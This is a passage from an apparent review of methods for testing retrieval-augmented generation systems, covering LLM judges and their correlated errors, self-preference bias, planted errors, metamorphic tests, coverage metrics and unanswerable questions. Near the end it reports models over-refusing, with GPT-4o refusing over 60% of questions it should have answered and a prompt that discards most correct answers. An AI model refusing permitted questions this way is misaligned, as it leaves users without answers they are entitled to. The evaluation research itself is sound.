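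A second reply is to combine the verdicts of several judges, but the gain is limited because LLM judges tend to fail on the same items. Yang and colleagues measured this with a coefficient ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. When they sampled one model several times, ρ was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but their formula puts it at about 81% when ρ is 0.7. Mixing different models also improved accuracy less than independent errors would predict.

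Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, got better results by choosing the jury separately for each answer. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo took ten models and trained a predictor for each one, which estimates from features such as the answer's length and vocabulary whether that judge will agree with human experts. The most trustworthy judges for the answer at hand then vote, with weights based on their predicted reliability. The table gives the average Kendall's tau with human groundedness scores over ten random splits of the data:

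| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury chosen for each answer | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, weights fitted to human labels | 0.65 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, plain average | 0.58 |

The plain average of the ten judges' scores did worse than the best single judge, presumably because some of the ten were weak models. A team that adds judges without checking them can therefore pay ten times as much for a worse score. The adaptive jury beat the best judge by a modest margin, but it needs human labels to train its predictors. What the predictors learned carried over only partly to subjects missing from the training data.

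Every judge that Li and colleagues examined closely did worse on long answers than on short ones. In their data, short answers were mostly either fully grounded or severely ungrounded. Many long answers were moderately ungrounded, and judges had trouble telling these from fully grounded ones. A judge validated on one-sentence answers about refunds may therefore not do as well on page-long reports.

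The remaining option is to validate the judge on the team's own material. Zeloni and colleagues require this for every client before a judge can influence the release decision. Two people label a set of answers independently and then resolve their differences. The set needs at least 30 answers for a rough check and 100 or more for a serious one, with some borderline cases and at least 30% of answers in the rarer class. The team also reports the agreement between the two people, as an upper limit on what to expect from the judge. The validation no longer holds if the team changes the judge model or its version.

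Thirty answers allow only a rough check. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and with 100 answers it is still about 8. The 30% rule exists because a random sample of 100 answers from a fairly good system might contain only ten bad ones, too few to estimate how many the judge catches. The enriched sample includes enough bad answers to estimate this, but raw agreement and precision measured on it won't apply to ordinary traffic.

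A judge also needs to be checked again when its instructions change. In the first round of hand labels, kappa between Mohammadi and the judge was 0.89 on 30 question parts. Mohammadi then added a category for answers that were correct but included an unsupported extra claim, and kappa fell to 0.45 on a new sample. Five of the 12 disagreements in that second round were Mohammadi's mistakes. In a third round with clearer rules, kappa was 0.52 for Haiku and 0.61 for Sonnet 5.5.

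For the shop, this suggests having two support staff, who know the refund policy, each label about a hundred answers before seeing the judge's verdicts. They should then go through the disagreements one by one, since some will be due to a bad judge and others to an unclear policy page. The shop should also check what the judge receives, because Zeloni and colleagues found a bug before their final runs that had silently limited the number of documents passed to the judge. The judge could therefore have marked claims as unsupported without receiving the page that supports them.

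## Experiments with planted errors and controlled rewordings

An experimenter who plants an error knows the right verdict in advance, without human labels. If the shop changes "30 days" to "45 days" in a good answer, a judge that compares the answer with the refund policy should flag it. The record of the change serves as the missing test oracle. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds a practical reason for planting errors: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label.

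The simplest method is to edit the answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), for example, has a model insert a mistake such as a wrong dose into a medical answer, then grades both versions against the same criteria. The edit can leave traces, though, such as a sentence that no longer fits the sentences around it.

### A false claim in the source passages

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted the error one step earlier, in the passages. They took 300 questions from GaRAGe, a collection with human-written answers and labels showing which passages answer each question. For each question, a language model picked one claim the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated or implied it, so that they all supported a plausible but false version.

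One question was how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, affected attendance in 2024. The original passage gives a 48% jump, and the rewritten one gives 35%. A system given the rewritten passage should answer 35%, which is faithful to its context but false according to the original.

Automatic checks removed bad rewrites, such as passages that still contained the original value, and left 275 records. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions using the changed passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, with no information about what had changed.

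Because a model wrote each answer in the normal way, there was no clumsy edit to reveal the error to the judge. But only about half of the answers gave the planted false version alone. In the rest, the model gave the true version from memory, gave both versions, declined to answer, reported a conflict between passages or avoided the claim. GPT-5.4, this time with access to the record of changes, sorted the answers into these groups, so the experiment still depends on a language model for some of its labels.

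The judges flagged an answer 84.6% of the time (95% interval 81.5–87.6) when it gave only the false version, and 66.7% of the time when it gave both versions. They also had to name the passage that showed the error, and at least 94% of the time they named one that the experimenters had changed. This would help a developer investigate the flag.

Every planted error in this experiment contradicted the original passages. The 84.6% therefore doesn't measure how often these judges would catch a claim that the passages never mention, such as the shop's invented promise of a return label.

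### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers too highly, may have affected Bal and Puhan's results and Mohammadi's. The Eval-Pair Matrix gets its name from the table of judges and answers that can test for it. These are the shares of answers containing the planted claim that each judge flagged:

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
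|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each model judging its own answers. Comparing a judge's diagonal figure with the rest of its row mixes how strictly it judges its own answers with differences between the answers themselves. Gemini caught 90.6% of the errors in its own answers and about 86% of those in the other models' answers. But the other two judges also caught the most errors in Gemini's answers, so the errors there were probably easier to spot.

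Selvam and Ghosh instead compared the three judges on the same answer. For an answer *a* by model *g*, let *Y*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* flags it and 0 if not. The same-model effect is

Δₐ = *Y*_g − ½ (sum of *Y*ⱼ over the other two judges).

If GPT-5.4 passes its own answer and one of the other two judges flags it, Δₐ is 0 − ½ = −0.5. The average effect over the answers that adopted the false claim was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The judges were therefore not noticeably lenient towards their own models' errors, although the interval is also consistent with a small effect.

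In this experiment, the averages over the whole table happen to give nearly the same result, 82.8% on the diagonal and 83.3% off it. Each model's answers make up a third of both averages, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel. They would not cancel in an incomplete table or in a comparison within one judge's row.

Even the same-answer comparison can mislead when it covers a single model. The effect was +6.0 points for Gemini, −3.8 for GPT and −3.7 for Grok, and only Gemini's interval excluded zero. But Gemini flagged more errors than the other judges in every model's answers. Subtracting each judge's average strictness and each model's average difficulty from the table leaves an effect of about half a point or less for all three.

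Studies of other tasks have found more self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass tests that the experimenters could run. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own faulty code as that of unrelated models. The ratio is high partly because GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall and so rarely passed other models' faulty code. On a test of following simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a reliable bias. Combining judges from several companies reduced the bias there but didn't remove it.

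Some apparent self-preference is just poor judging of hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had judges compare their own inferior answers with better ones, then replaced each judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better, only 7 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. About half of the earlier findings the team rechecked lost statistical significance.

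The task also matters. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people and by models. Both models preferred machine-written passages when asked about quality. When asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, but Llama 2 still did. Llama 2 also favoured GPT-3.5's passages over human ones, so at least part of its bias was towards machine-written text in general.

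The RAG and code results may differ because the errors had different origins. In the Eval-Pair Matrix, the false claim came from the passages, so a model that could read the originals had no particular reason to miss it. A model that writes faulty code may miss the fault for the same reason it made it. The near-zero effect is good evidence that these judges don't favor their own models' writing when they have a source to check it against. It isn't evidence that a model will notice its own misreading of the refund policy, so a judge from another company is still the safer choice.

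### Refusals and conflicting passages

The judges also flagged many answers that had avoided the planted claim. Counted against the record of changes, these flags are false alarms:

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the true version from memory | 42 | 0% |
| Went off the topic or avoided the claim | 606 | 4.1% |
| Declined or called the evidence insufficient | 376 | 34.6% |
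| Reported that the passages conflicted | 51 | 90.2% |

Ordinary answers caused few of these flags. Refusals and reports of conflict accounted for 176 of the 209 false alarms.

A human reviewer checked 25 of the 209 and found that none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with the effects of an accounting rule that the sources attribute to another body. The judges were told to flag any factual error, but the label recorded only the planted one.

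The same mismatch affects another result. When answers avoided the planted claim, judges flagged those from their own models 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to the mismatch and to differences in how often the models declined, rather than to self-preference. The review is inconclusive because one person did it and, with 25 cases, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%.

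The design of the experiment probably caused many of the flags on refusals and conflicts. One answer reported that the passages conflicted on whether National Dog Month promotes or discourages dog adoption. That was true of the changed passages, but the judges saw only the originals, which contain no such conflict. In a deployed system the judge normally sees the same passages as the model, so an accurate report of a conflict should pass. The 90.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how judges treat such reports in practice.

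If the shop's search returns both last year's 14-day policy and the current 30-day one, the best available answer may be one that mentions the conflict. The shop should label refusals and reports of conflict separately and decide which are acceptable before counting a judge's false alarms.

### Testing a relation between answers

Metamorphic testing lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that sin(0.7) equals sin(π − 0.7). For the shop, "How long do I have to get a refund?" and "What is the deadline for a refund?" should produce the same period. If the shop changes the policy page from 30 days to 45, the answer should change to 45.

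Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, apply the idea to the claims in an answer. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one several times, half with synonyms and half with antonyms or negations. Another model then checks each rewritten claim against the retrieved context. If the original claim is right, the context should support the synonym versions and contradict the antonym versions. The method assigns these penalties:

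| Verdict on the rewritten claim | Synonym version | Antonym version |
|---|---|---|
| The context supports it | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The context contradicts it | 1 | 0 |

Each claim's score is its average penalty, and the answer gets the score of its worst claim. One false claim among ten therefore can't be offset by the other nine, as it can be with faithfulness.

In the worked example, a user asks if pregnant women can take ibuprofen for back pain. The system answers that it is "safe throughout pregnancy", but the retrieved text warns against it in the third trimester. A synonym version might be "Ibuprofen poses no risk at any stage of pregnancy". The context contradicts this, so the penalty is 1. The context supports a proper negation, "Ibuprofen is unsafe at some stage of pregnancy", so its penalty is also 1. The example scores 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.5.

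The model has to reword claims carefully. If it had used "Ibuprofen is unsafe throughout pregnancy" as the opposite, the context wouldn't support it, and the penalty would fall to 0.5 or 0. The method may also miss invented claims. The context neither supports nor contradicts the shop's promise of a return label, so both versions should get "not sure" and the claim should score exactly 0.5. Whether the method catches the claim depends on whether the threshold is a score to exceed or a score to reach, and the paper describes it both ways.

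Sok and colleagues tested the method on 67 chatbot answers based on a company's internal documents, 31 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. They tried 26 configurations and reran four of the best with five random seeds each. The highest average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 (precision 0.92, recall 0.96). These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers used the same 67 answers to choose the configurations and to evaluate them. The paper reports no ordinary faithfulness score for those answers, so readers can't tell how much the rewriting adds.

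MetaRAG rewrites the answer but never runs the RAG system again. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), who also proposed chunk coverage, test the system itself with 11 changes to the documents, the chunks or the search settings. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, inserting irrelevant sentences or moving the chunk boundaries. Others should change it, such as adding a statement that contradicts the original. A judge first checks whether the evidence needed for the answer survived, because heavy noise can destroy it.

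Across five datasets and 28,500 tests, the expected relation failed in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. In one failure, the system first answered correctly that a runner's main obstacle in marathon training was a minor ankle sprain. After the chunk boundaries moved, it named the difficulty of fitting training around a full-time job. The document contained the same facts, but the search found a different part of it. The system retrieved only one chunk per question, which probably made it unusually sensitive to such changes.

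The failure rates are hard to interpret without a control. On the ConvFinQA dataset, five kinds of noise added to the retrieved chunks (off-topic sentences, code fragments, garbled sentences, empty filler and typos) each produced a failure rate of 4.3%. On RepLiQA, the same five produced rates of 9.0% to 9.7%. Such different changes are unlikely to do equal damage, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Kim and colleagues repeated the judge's verdicts but didn't report rerunning the whole system with nothing changed. A team using this method should do that first, and count only failures above the failure rate from those reruns as effects of the change.

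They also compared their method with Ragas at detecting wrong answers after a change. Their method achieved an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the four financial datasets, while the best Ragas metric reached 0.570. The comparison favours their method, as they partly acknowledge, because they kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the change. A team without reference answers can't select its questions this way. If a harmless change should leave a correct answer unchanged, checking that the answer stayed the same amounts to checking that it is still correct. On the financial datasets both checks compare numbers exactly, which explains the perfect score.

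Contradictory documents are harder to test with because the tester has to decide what the system should do. Kim and colleagues counted it as a failure when the system ignored a planted statement about a yoga studio's new classes and repeated its original answer. In their repair experiments, however, a stronger model adopted a planted contradiction, so they described the fault as persisting. Either expectation can be reasonable, depending on the situation. The shop wants the system to follow an updated refund page and ignore an old one, so its test documents need dates or some other sign of which page is current.

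Rewording the question takes less work, since the documents and index stay the same. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), models mostly recovered from reworded or corrupted questions when given the right documents, though making a question ambiguous still lowered performance. This suggests that a developer whose refund answers change with the wording should check the search step first.

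### Unrealistic errors and consistent mistakes

Planted errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on several datasets. It scored an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model was told to hallucinate, but only 66–69% on two datasets of natural errors. They also warn that the labels can be wrong, because a model told to make a mistake sometimes doesn't, and the supposedly clean answers may contain natural errors.

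Researchers have also not settled what counts as a realistic error. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) treats HaluEval's errors as real and uses answers swapped between questions as artificial ones. Detectors based on embeddings easily caught the swapped answers but failed completely on HaluEval, which had been almost trivial for the trained detector. How hard a planted error is to catch therefore depends on the detector as well as on how the experimenter made the error.

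Planted errors may still be useful for comparing detectors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which covers errors in image captions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 at locating planted errors and 0.10 at locating real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07, so the two models ranked in the same order on both. A team could reasonably use planted errors to reject a judge that misses obvious contradictions, but it would need real errors to estimate how many a judge will miss in use.

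Metamorphic tests miss a different kind of error, because a relation can hold when both answers are wrong. If the search always finds last year's refund page, the system will answer "14 days" to every rewording of the question and pass every consistency check. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls such repeated errors "ghost" hallucinations and finds them harder to detect than errors that change from run to run. Changing the current page to 45 days would expose this error, because the answer would still be 14 days. Both tests would miss a mistake in the current page itself, which the shop could find only by checking the page against the actual policy.

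## Test-generation experiments: covering the documents and finding failures

A system can get excellent scores on a test set that leaves most of the document collection untested. Kim and colleagues illustrate this by extending their revenue example, in which the search returns the two chunks with the revenue figures and an irrelevant third chunk about the company's headquarters, and the answer has a faithfulness of 1.0. If the collection contains 100 chunks and every test question retrieves the same three, the tests have exercised only 3% of it.

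### Chunk coverage

Chunk coverage is the share of all chunks that at least one test question retrieves:

chunk coverage(*T*) = |⋃ *R*ₖ(*q*)| / |*C*|,

where *C* is the set of all chunks, *R*ₖ(*q*) is the set of *k* chunks the search returns for question *q*, and the union covers every question in the test set *T*. A chunk counts once, however many questions retrieve it. If the shop has 1,000 chunks and retrieves five per question, 20 questions can cover at most 10% of them, and less if several ask about refunds.

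Calculating coverage requires only a log of retrieved chunks, so it needs no test oracle, but it also can't find faults by itself. A search that returns the shipping page for a question about refunds adds to coverage just as a correct search would. So does a nonsense question, since a top-*k* search normally returns *k* chunks whatever the user types. Retrieving ten chunks instead of five also raises coverage without any new questions, so test sets are comparable only under the same search settings.

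Kim and colleagues use coverage to decide which questions to write next:

1. Run every test question through the search and record the chunks it returns.
2. Calculate coverage, and stop if it has reached the target or the budget of searches has run out.
3. List the chunks that no question has retrieved.
4. Give each of these chunks to a language model and ask for one or more questions that should retrieve it.
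5. Add the new questions to the test set and start again.

If no test question has retrieved the shop's sale exception, for example, the model might generate "Can I get my money back on something I bought in the sale?" Checking each question in the loop takes little compute because the system only runs the search and doesn't generate an answer.

The experiments used four financial collections and one clinical collection, made from hospital records of patients with abdominal conditions. The financial collections came with questions, but the clinical one did not, so GPT-4o-mini wrote questions for it using this loop. In the table, "attainable coverage" is the coverage after running every available question, with three chunks retrieved per question. The last two columns show how many questions were needed to reach half the attainable coverage.

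| Collection | Chunks | Questions | Attainable coverage | Coverage-guided order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (clinical) | 2,160 | 1,709 | 25.4% | 248 | 530 |
| ConvFinQA | 13,444 | 3,454 | 13.3% | 871 | 1,226 |
| FinQA | 16,940 | 6,251 | 16.9% | 1,406 | 2,115 |
| TAT-DQA | 16,552 | 9,059 | 24.0% | 1,948 | 2,925 |
| VQAonBD | 5,722 | 9,813 | 38.3% | 1,080 | 2,096 |

Coverage-guided selection reached half of attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than random selection on average. Some speed-up was inevitable, because the guided method picks whichever question adds the most new chunks. The target was also modest, at less than 13% of the clinical chunks and less than 7% of ConvFinQA's.

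The low coverage of the clinical collection is more surprising. GPT-4o-mini wrote its questions to reach chunks that earlier questions had missed, yet all 1,709 retrieved only about 550 different chunks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable to phrase questions that reached the rest. Similarities between patient records may also contribute, since a question about one patient's scan could match many others. A tester who uses this loop knows which chunk each question was meant to retrieve, so a search that doesn't return it is worth investigating as a possible retrieval fault.

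Full coverage is rarely a sensible goal, because collections contain boilerplate and pages nobody asks about. It can also be infeasible. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) has 500 questions for 500,000 documents, so even if the system retrieved ten new documents for each question, the tests would cover only 1% of the collection.

### Coverage and fault detection

To test whether broader coverage exposes problems sooner, Kim and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the system scored exactly zero on a metric such as faithfulness or contextual precision. This standard is lenient because a partly invented answer doesn't count as a failure.

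They then grouped failures into faults, so that ten questions failing because of the same bad search result would count only once. They assigned two failures to the same fault if their retrieved chunks had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of chunks two sets share divided by the number of distinct chunks across both. Two sets of three chunks can only have a similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so both questions had to retrieve the same three chunks. Questions that shared only two chunks counted as separate faults, even if one bad setting had caused both failures. The researchers report that thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 gave almost the same results, but all of those thresholds require identical sets.

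The measure of speed was APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. For *n* tests and *m* faults,

APFD = 1 − (*t*₁ + … + *t*ₘ) / (*nm*) + 1/(2*n*),

where *tᵢ* is the position of the first test that exposes fault *i*. A score of 0.8 means that the average fault appears about 20% of the way through the tests. For contextual precision on VQAonBD, random order scored 0.669 and coverage-guided order 0.839, so the average fault appeared after roughly 1,600 questions instead of 3,200.

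On the financial collections, the guided order improved APFD by 10% to 25% over random order. In the clinical tests, it raised APFD by about 20% on three metrics and by under 1% on faithfulness, but lowered it by 3% on groundedness, which the study scored separately. When GPT-5-mini wrote the clinical questions instead, the guided order did better on all five metrics.

Part of this gain comes from the definition of a fault. A fault is a distinct set of retrieved chunks, and the guided order tries distinct sets first, so it would tend to find faults earlier even if failures occurred at random. The results fit this explanation. The largest gain, 25%, was in a case with about four failures per fault, where random order wastes many tests on repeats. The smallest gain among the financial cases, 10%, was in one with about 1.5 failures per fault. Shuffling the failures among the questions and recalculating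 APFD would show how much of the gain comes from the definition alone.

The guided order also finds no additional faults if the team runs every question, so it helps only when the team can run just some of them. For the shop, the list of chunks that no test has retrieved may be more useful than the coverage percentage, because someone who knows the business can quickly see whether the list includes anything important.

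### Semantic test coverage

Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, estimate coverage without running the search. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group, embed the chunks and the test questions with the same model and measure the cosine distance from each chunk to its nearest question. Their basic score is

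basic coverage = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ mindist(*dᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of chunks and mindist(*dᵢ*) is the distance from chunk *dᵢ* to the nearest question.

Semantic coverage measures how close the questions are to the documents in subject matter, while chunk coverage measures which chunks the system retrieved. Suppose the shop's sale exception has its own chunk, but the reranker always puts it sixth and the system keeps only five. The chunk would score well on semantic coverage because the refund question is close to it in meaning, but chunk coverage would show that the system never retrieved it. Semantic coverage is still useful early on because a team can calculate it before building the rest of the system.

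Coverage scores are hard to interpret on their own. In one demonstration, Broestl and colleagues mixed an investment fund's prospectus with a document about birds, then measured how well five questions about the fund covered the combined text. The two groups of fund chunks scored 86.5% and 87.4%, and the bird chunks scored 43.2% although no question mentioned birds. A score of 43% can therefore mean that no question tested the topic. The researchers warn that the score is relative and suits comparisons between test sets. They also present the low bird score as a way to spot irrelevant documents, but a relevant page that no question tested could score just as low.

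In their other demonstration, a product team had 31 questions for 415 chunks of documentation, and coverage was 69.4%. A language model wrote more questions on the neglected topics, which raised coverage to 77.6%. An increase was almost certain, because adding a question can shorten the distance between a chunk and its nearest question but cannot lengthen it. The researchers did not test whether the larger set found more faults.

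Broestl and colleagues also propose a weighted score that groups the chunks by topic and gives larger groups more weight. By their formula, this score always equals basic coverage, because averaging within groups and then weighting by group size gives the plain average over all chunks. A third version can differ from basic coverage because it gives a group zero if no question comes within a set distance of the group's centre.

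### RAG-TESTER

RAG-TESTER, by Maiztegui and colleagues, generates complete test cases and scores the system's answers. GPT-5 Nano can write the documents, and testers can add their own. The tool divides each document into sections, and GPT-4.1 Nano writes questions with expected answers, using three strategies:

- It picks the hardest passages to read, according to the Flesch Reading Ease score, a readability formula.
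- It writes questions that the document can't answer, to see if the system declines.
- It writes questions about the sections it hasn't used yet.

This last strategy is another kind of document coverage. It tracks which sections the questions came from, whether or not the search ever returns them.

GPT-4.1 Nano then judges each answer on faithfulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and matching keywords. An answer fails if its average score is below 0.5 or if the judge rates it unfaithful.

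The experiment used 30 generated PDFs and 30 real ones, with 50 questions for each. The 3,000 questions ran on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, for 72,000 executions. A baseline version of the tool, without the three strategies, wrote another 3,000 questions for the same documents and combinations. RAG-TESTER's questions produced 21,633 failures and the baseline's produced 20,293, a gain of 6.6%. Adding up the results by model shows where the gain came from:

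| Models tested | RAG-TESTER failures | Baseline failures |
|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models | 8,880 | 7,132 |
| Three open-weight models | 8,448 | 7,879 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 4,305 | 5,282 |
| Total | 21,633 | 20,293 |

The gain was about 25% on the OpenAI models, but Llama 3.2 failed more often on the simpler questions than on RAG-TESTER's. Maiztegui and colleagues explain that this model is so weak that any question can make it fail. That would explain a small gain, but not why RAG-TESTER's questions produced almost a thousand fewer failures. Perhaps Llama often declined to answer, which would be correct for the unanswerable questions that only RAG-TESTER generated.

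The judge's errors make the overall gain less certain. The researchers sampled 382 of the 41,926 failures found by both methods, had four larger language models vote on whether each was genuine, and reviewed six unclear cases by hand. They found that 308 of the 382 were genuine, which gives the judge a precision of 80.6%. If its precision were the same for both methods, about 4,200 of RAG-TESTER's failures and about 3,900 of the baseline's would be false alarms, and the gain would still be 6.6%.

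But precision may differ between the two methods, and Maiztegui and colleagues report only the combined figure. If precision were 78% for RAG-TESTER and 83% for the baseline, each would have found about 16,900 genuine failures and the gain would disappear. A difference of that size is plausible because the two sets contain different kinds of questions. The sample also contained no answers that had passed, so it doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which did only a little better than guessing in Zeloni and colleagues' comparison with labelled answers.

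Some of the failures may also come from vague questions, because a question written from one passage often makes sense only to someone who has just read that passage. One question asked for "the key financial figures" of New Mexico's conservation efforts without specifying which ones. The expected answer gave two totals from the passage GPT-4.1 Nano had used to write the question. The system instead gave the amounts spent on livestock water and clearing brush. The livestock water figure was in text it had retrieved from elsewhere in the document.

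The choice of documents made a much larger difference than the choice of questions. RAG-TESTER's questions produced failures in 37% of executions on the real PDFs (13,450) and 23% on the generated ones (8,183). Maiztegui and colleagues suggest irregular layouts, jargon and noisy formatting as reasons, and recommend always including real documents in the final tests. Each document had its own index, so the experiment did not test a major difficulty of real systems, which is finding the right document among many.

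### Generated questions and users' questions

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared generated questions with students' questions for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages. In a survey before the chatbot's release, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. Hit@5 in the table is the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five search results.

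| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions on the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page has the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Hit@5, dense search | 0.849 | 0.545 |
| Hit@5, hybrid search | 0.896 | 0.527 |

A typical generated question asked, in a full sentence, which administrative requirements students have to fulfil before they can register for another semester. The students themselves wrote things like "Timetable?" Generated questions tend to be long and to share vocabulary with the page they came from, which helps keyword matching. This may be why adding a keyword search improved Hit@5 by almost five points on the generated questions but not at all on the students'.

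Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the generated questions reversed the ranking of the two searches. The evidence for this is weak, because the Hit@5 scores on the students' questions, 0.545 and 0.527, differ by only three questions out of 165. The results do suggest that hybrid search took 1.7 times as long without a visible benefit. Neither search did well on the students' questions, since always returning the five most requested pages would also have scored 0.545.

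The students' questions have their own bias, since people filling in a survey may write less than they would to a chatbot. The difference in the number of questions doesn't explain the gap, though. In 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, Hit@5 for hybrid search never fell below 0.824.

Generated questions may still be good enough for some comparisons. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on four collections, two of which contained real users' questions from a software company's internal chatbots. For each collection, they ranked four search settings using about 100 human questions, then again using 100 generated ones. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 to 0.84 on measures that compare the answer with a reference. When they ranked five language models instead, the agreement was poor,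 and some rankings were reversed.

The search settings were easy to tell apart because they differed mainly in whether the system retrieved one, five or ten chunks. The good agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that generated questions can distinguish two similar settings. Agreement was much weaker for contextual precision, with an average tau of only 0.08. The generated questions scored high under every setting because one chunk, usually ranked near the top, was enough to answer them, while human questions often needed more than one. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and was also one of the five models tested, which may have distorted the ranking of models.

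Better instructions can make generated questions more realistic. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) describes a tool that lets testers specify the types of questions and users they expect. *Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (2025) used it to make half of the questions short or long search queries, and to word half differently from the document. Testers still have to guess the right proportions. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before release and keeping the generated set as a separate check.

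The shop needs both sets of questions. Questions spread evenly over the help pages would reveal a broken page that few customers visit. A sample of real customer questions would give a better estimate of how often the chatbot helps customers, and would include questions that the help pages can't answer.

### Questions without an answer

A question generator that works from the documents normally produces only questions the documents can answer. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) set out to generate unanswerable questions, which they divide into six kinds: those that lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, make no sense, ask for an unsupported format such as a photo, would be unsafe to answer, or are on topic but not covered by the documents.

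To write questions of the last kind, their software extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles on the same subjects, and has a language model write questions from the articles. It then searches the collection with each question and has a model confirm that none of the retrieved chunks contains the answer. Three of the researchers reviewed generated requests of all six kinds and found that 92% fitted their category.

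However, if the search misses a chunk that contains the answer, the question gets the label "unanswerable", and a system with a better search would later fail the test for answering it correctly. For a small collection, the shop can avoid this by having someone who knows the help pages review the questions.

A system may also draw an answer from its model's training instead of the documents. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote harder questions that require several facts, at least one of which is missing from the collection. Systems using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded acceptably to only 23–28% of them. Yet 12–19% of the responses matched the expected answer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' training. A tester has to decide whether such an answer passes,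 and the shop should fail it, as it would any other correct but unsupported answer.

Another approach is to start with an answerable question and damage the evidence. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to alter questions or passages, for example by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. Some of the changes were mild enough that the system should still answer. The best model refused correctly, and for the right reason, in 73.0% of cases with a single document and 47.4% with several. These scores don't establish the limits of current systems, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and a human reviewer judged 7–12% of a sample of the altered cases to be invalid.

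The mild changes also make it possible to measure unnecessary refusals. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time on the single-document cases, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. It would have scored extremely well on a test set of only unanswerable questions. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) extends such tests to search agents, with questions that take several steps to reach the unanswerable part.

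The balance between the two errors depends heavily on the prompt. Peng and colleagues tried three prompts on the same system with two sets of answerable questions, plus unanswerable ones generated for each collection:

| Prompt | Easier set: correct answers | Easier set: acceptable responses to unanswerable questions | Harder set: correct answers | Harder set: acceptable responses to unanswerable questions |
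|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Second | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Third | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The second prompt handled unanswerable questions far better than the default and lowered accuracy by at most five points. The third brought almost no further benefit and lost about two-thirds of the correct answers on the harder set. A team that tested its prompts only on unanswerable questions might well have chosen the third for its harder questions.

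## Reports from deployed systems: why testing continues after release

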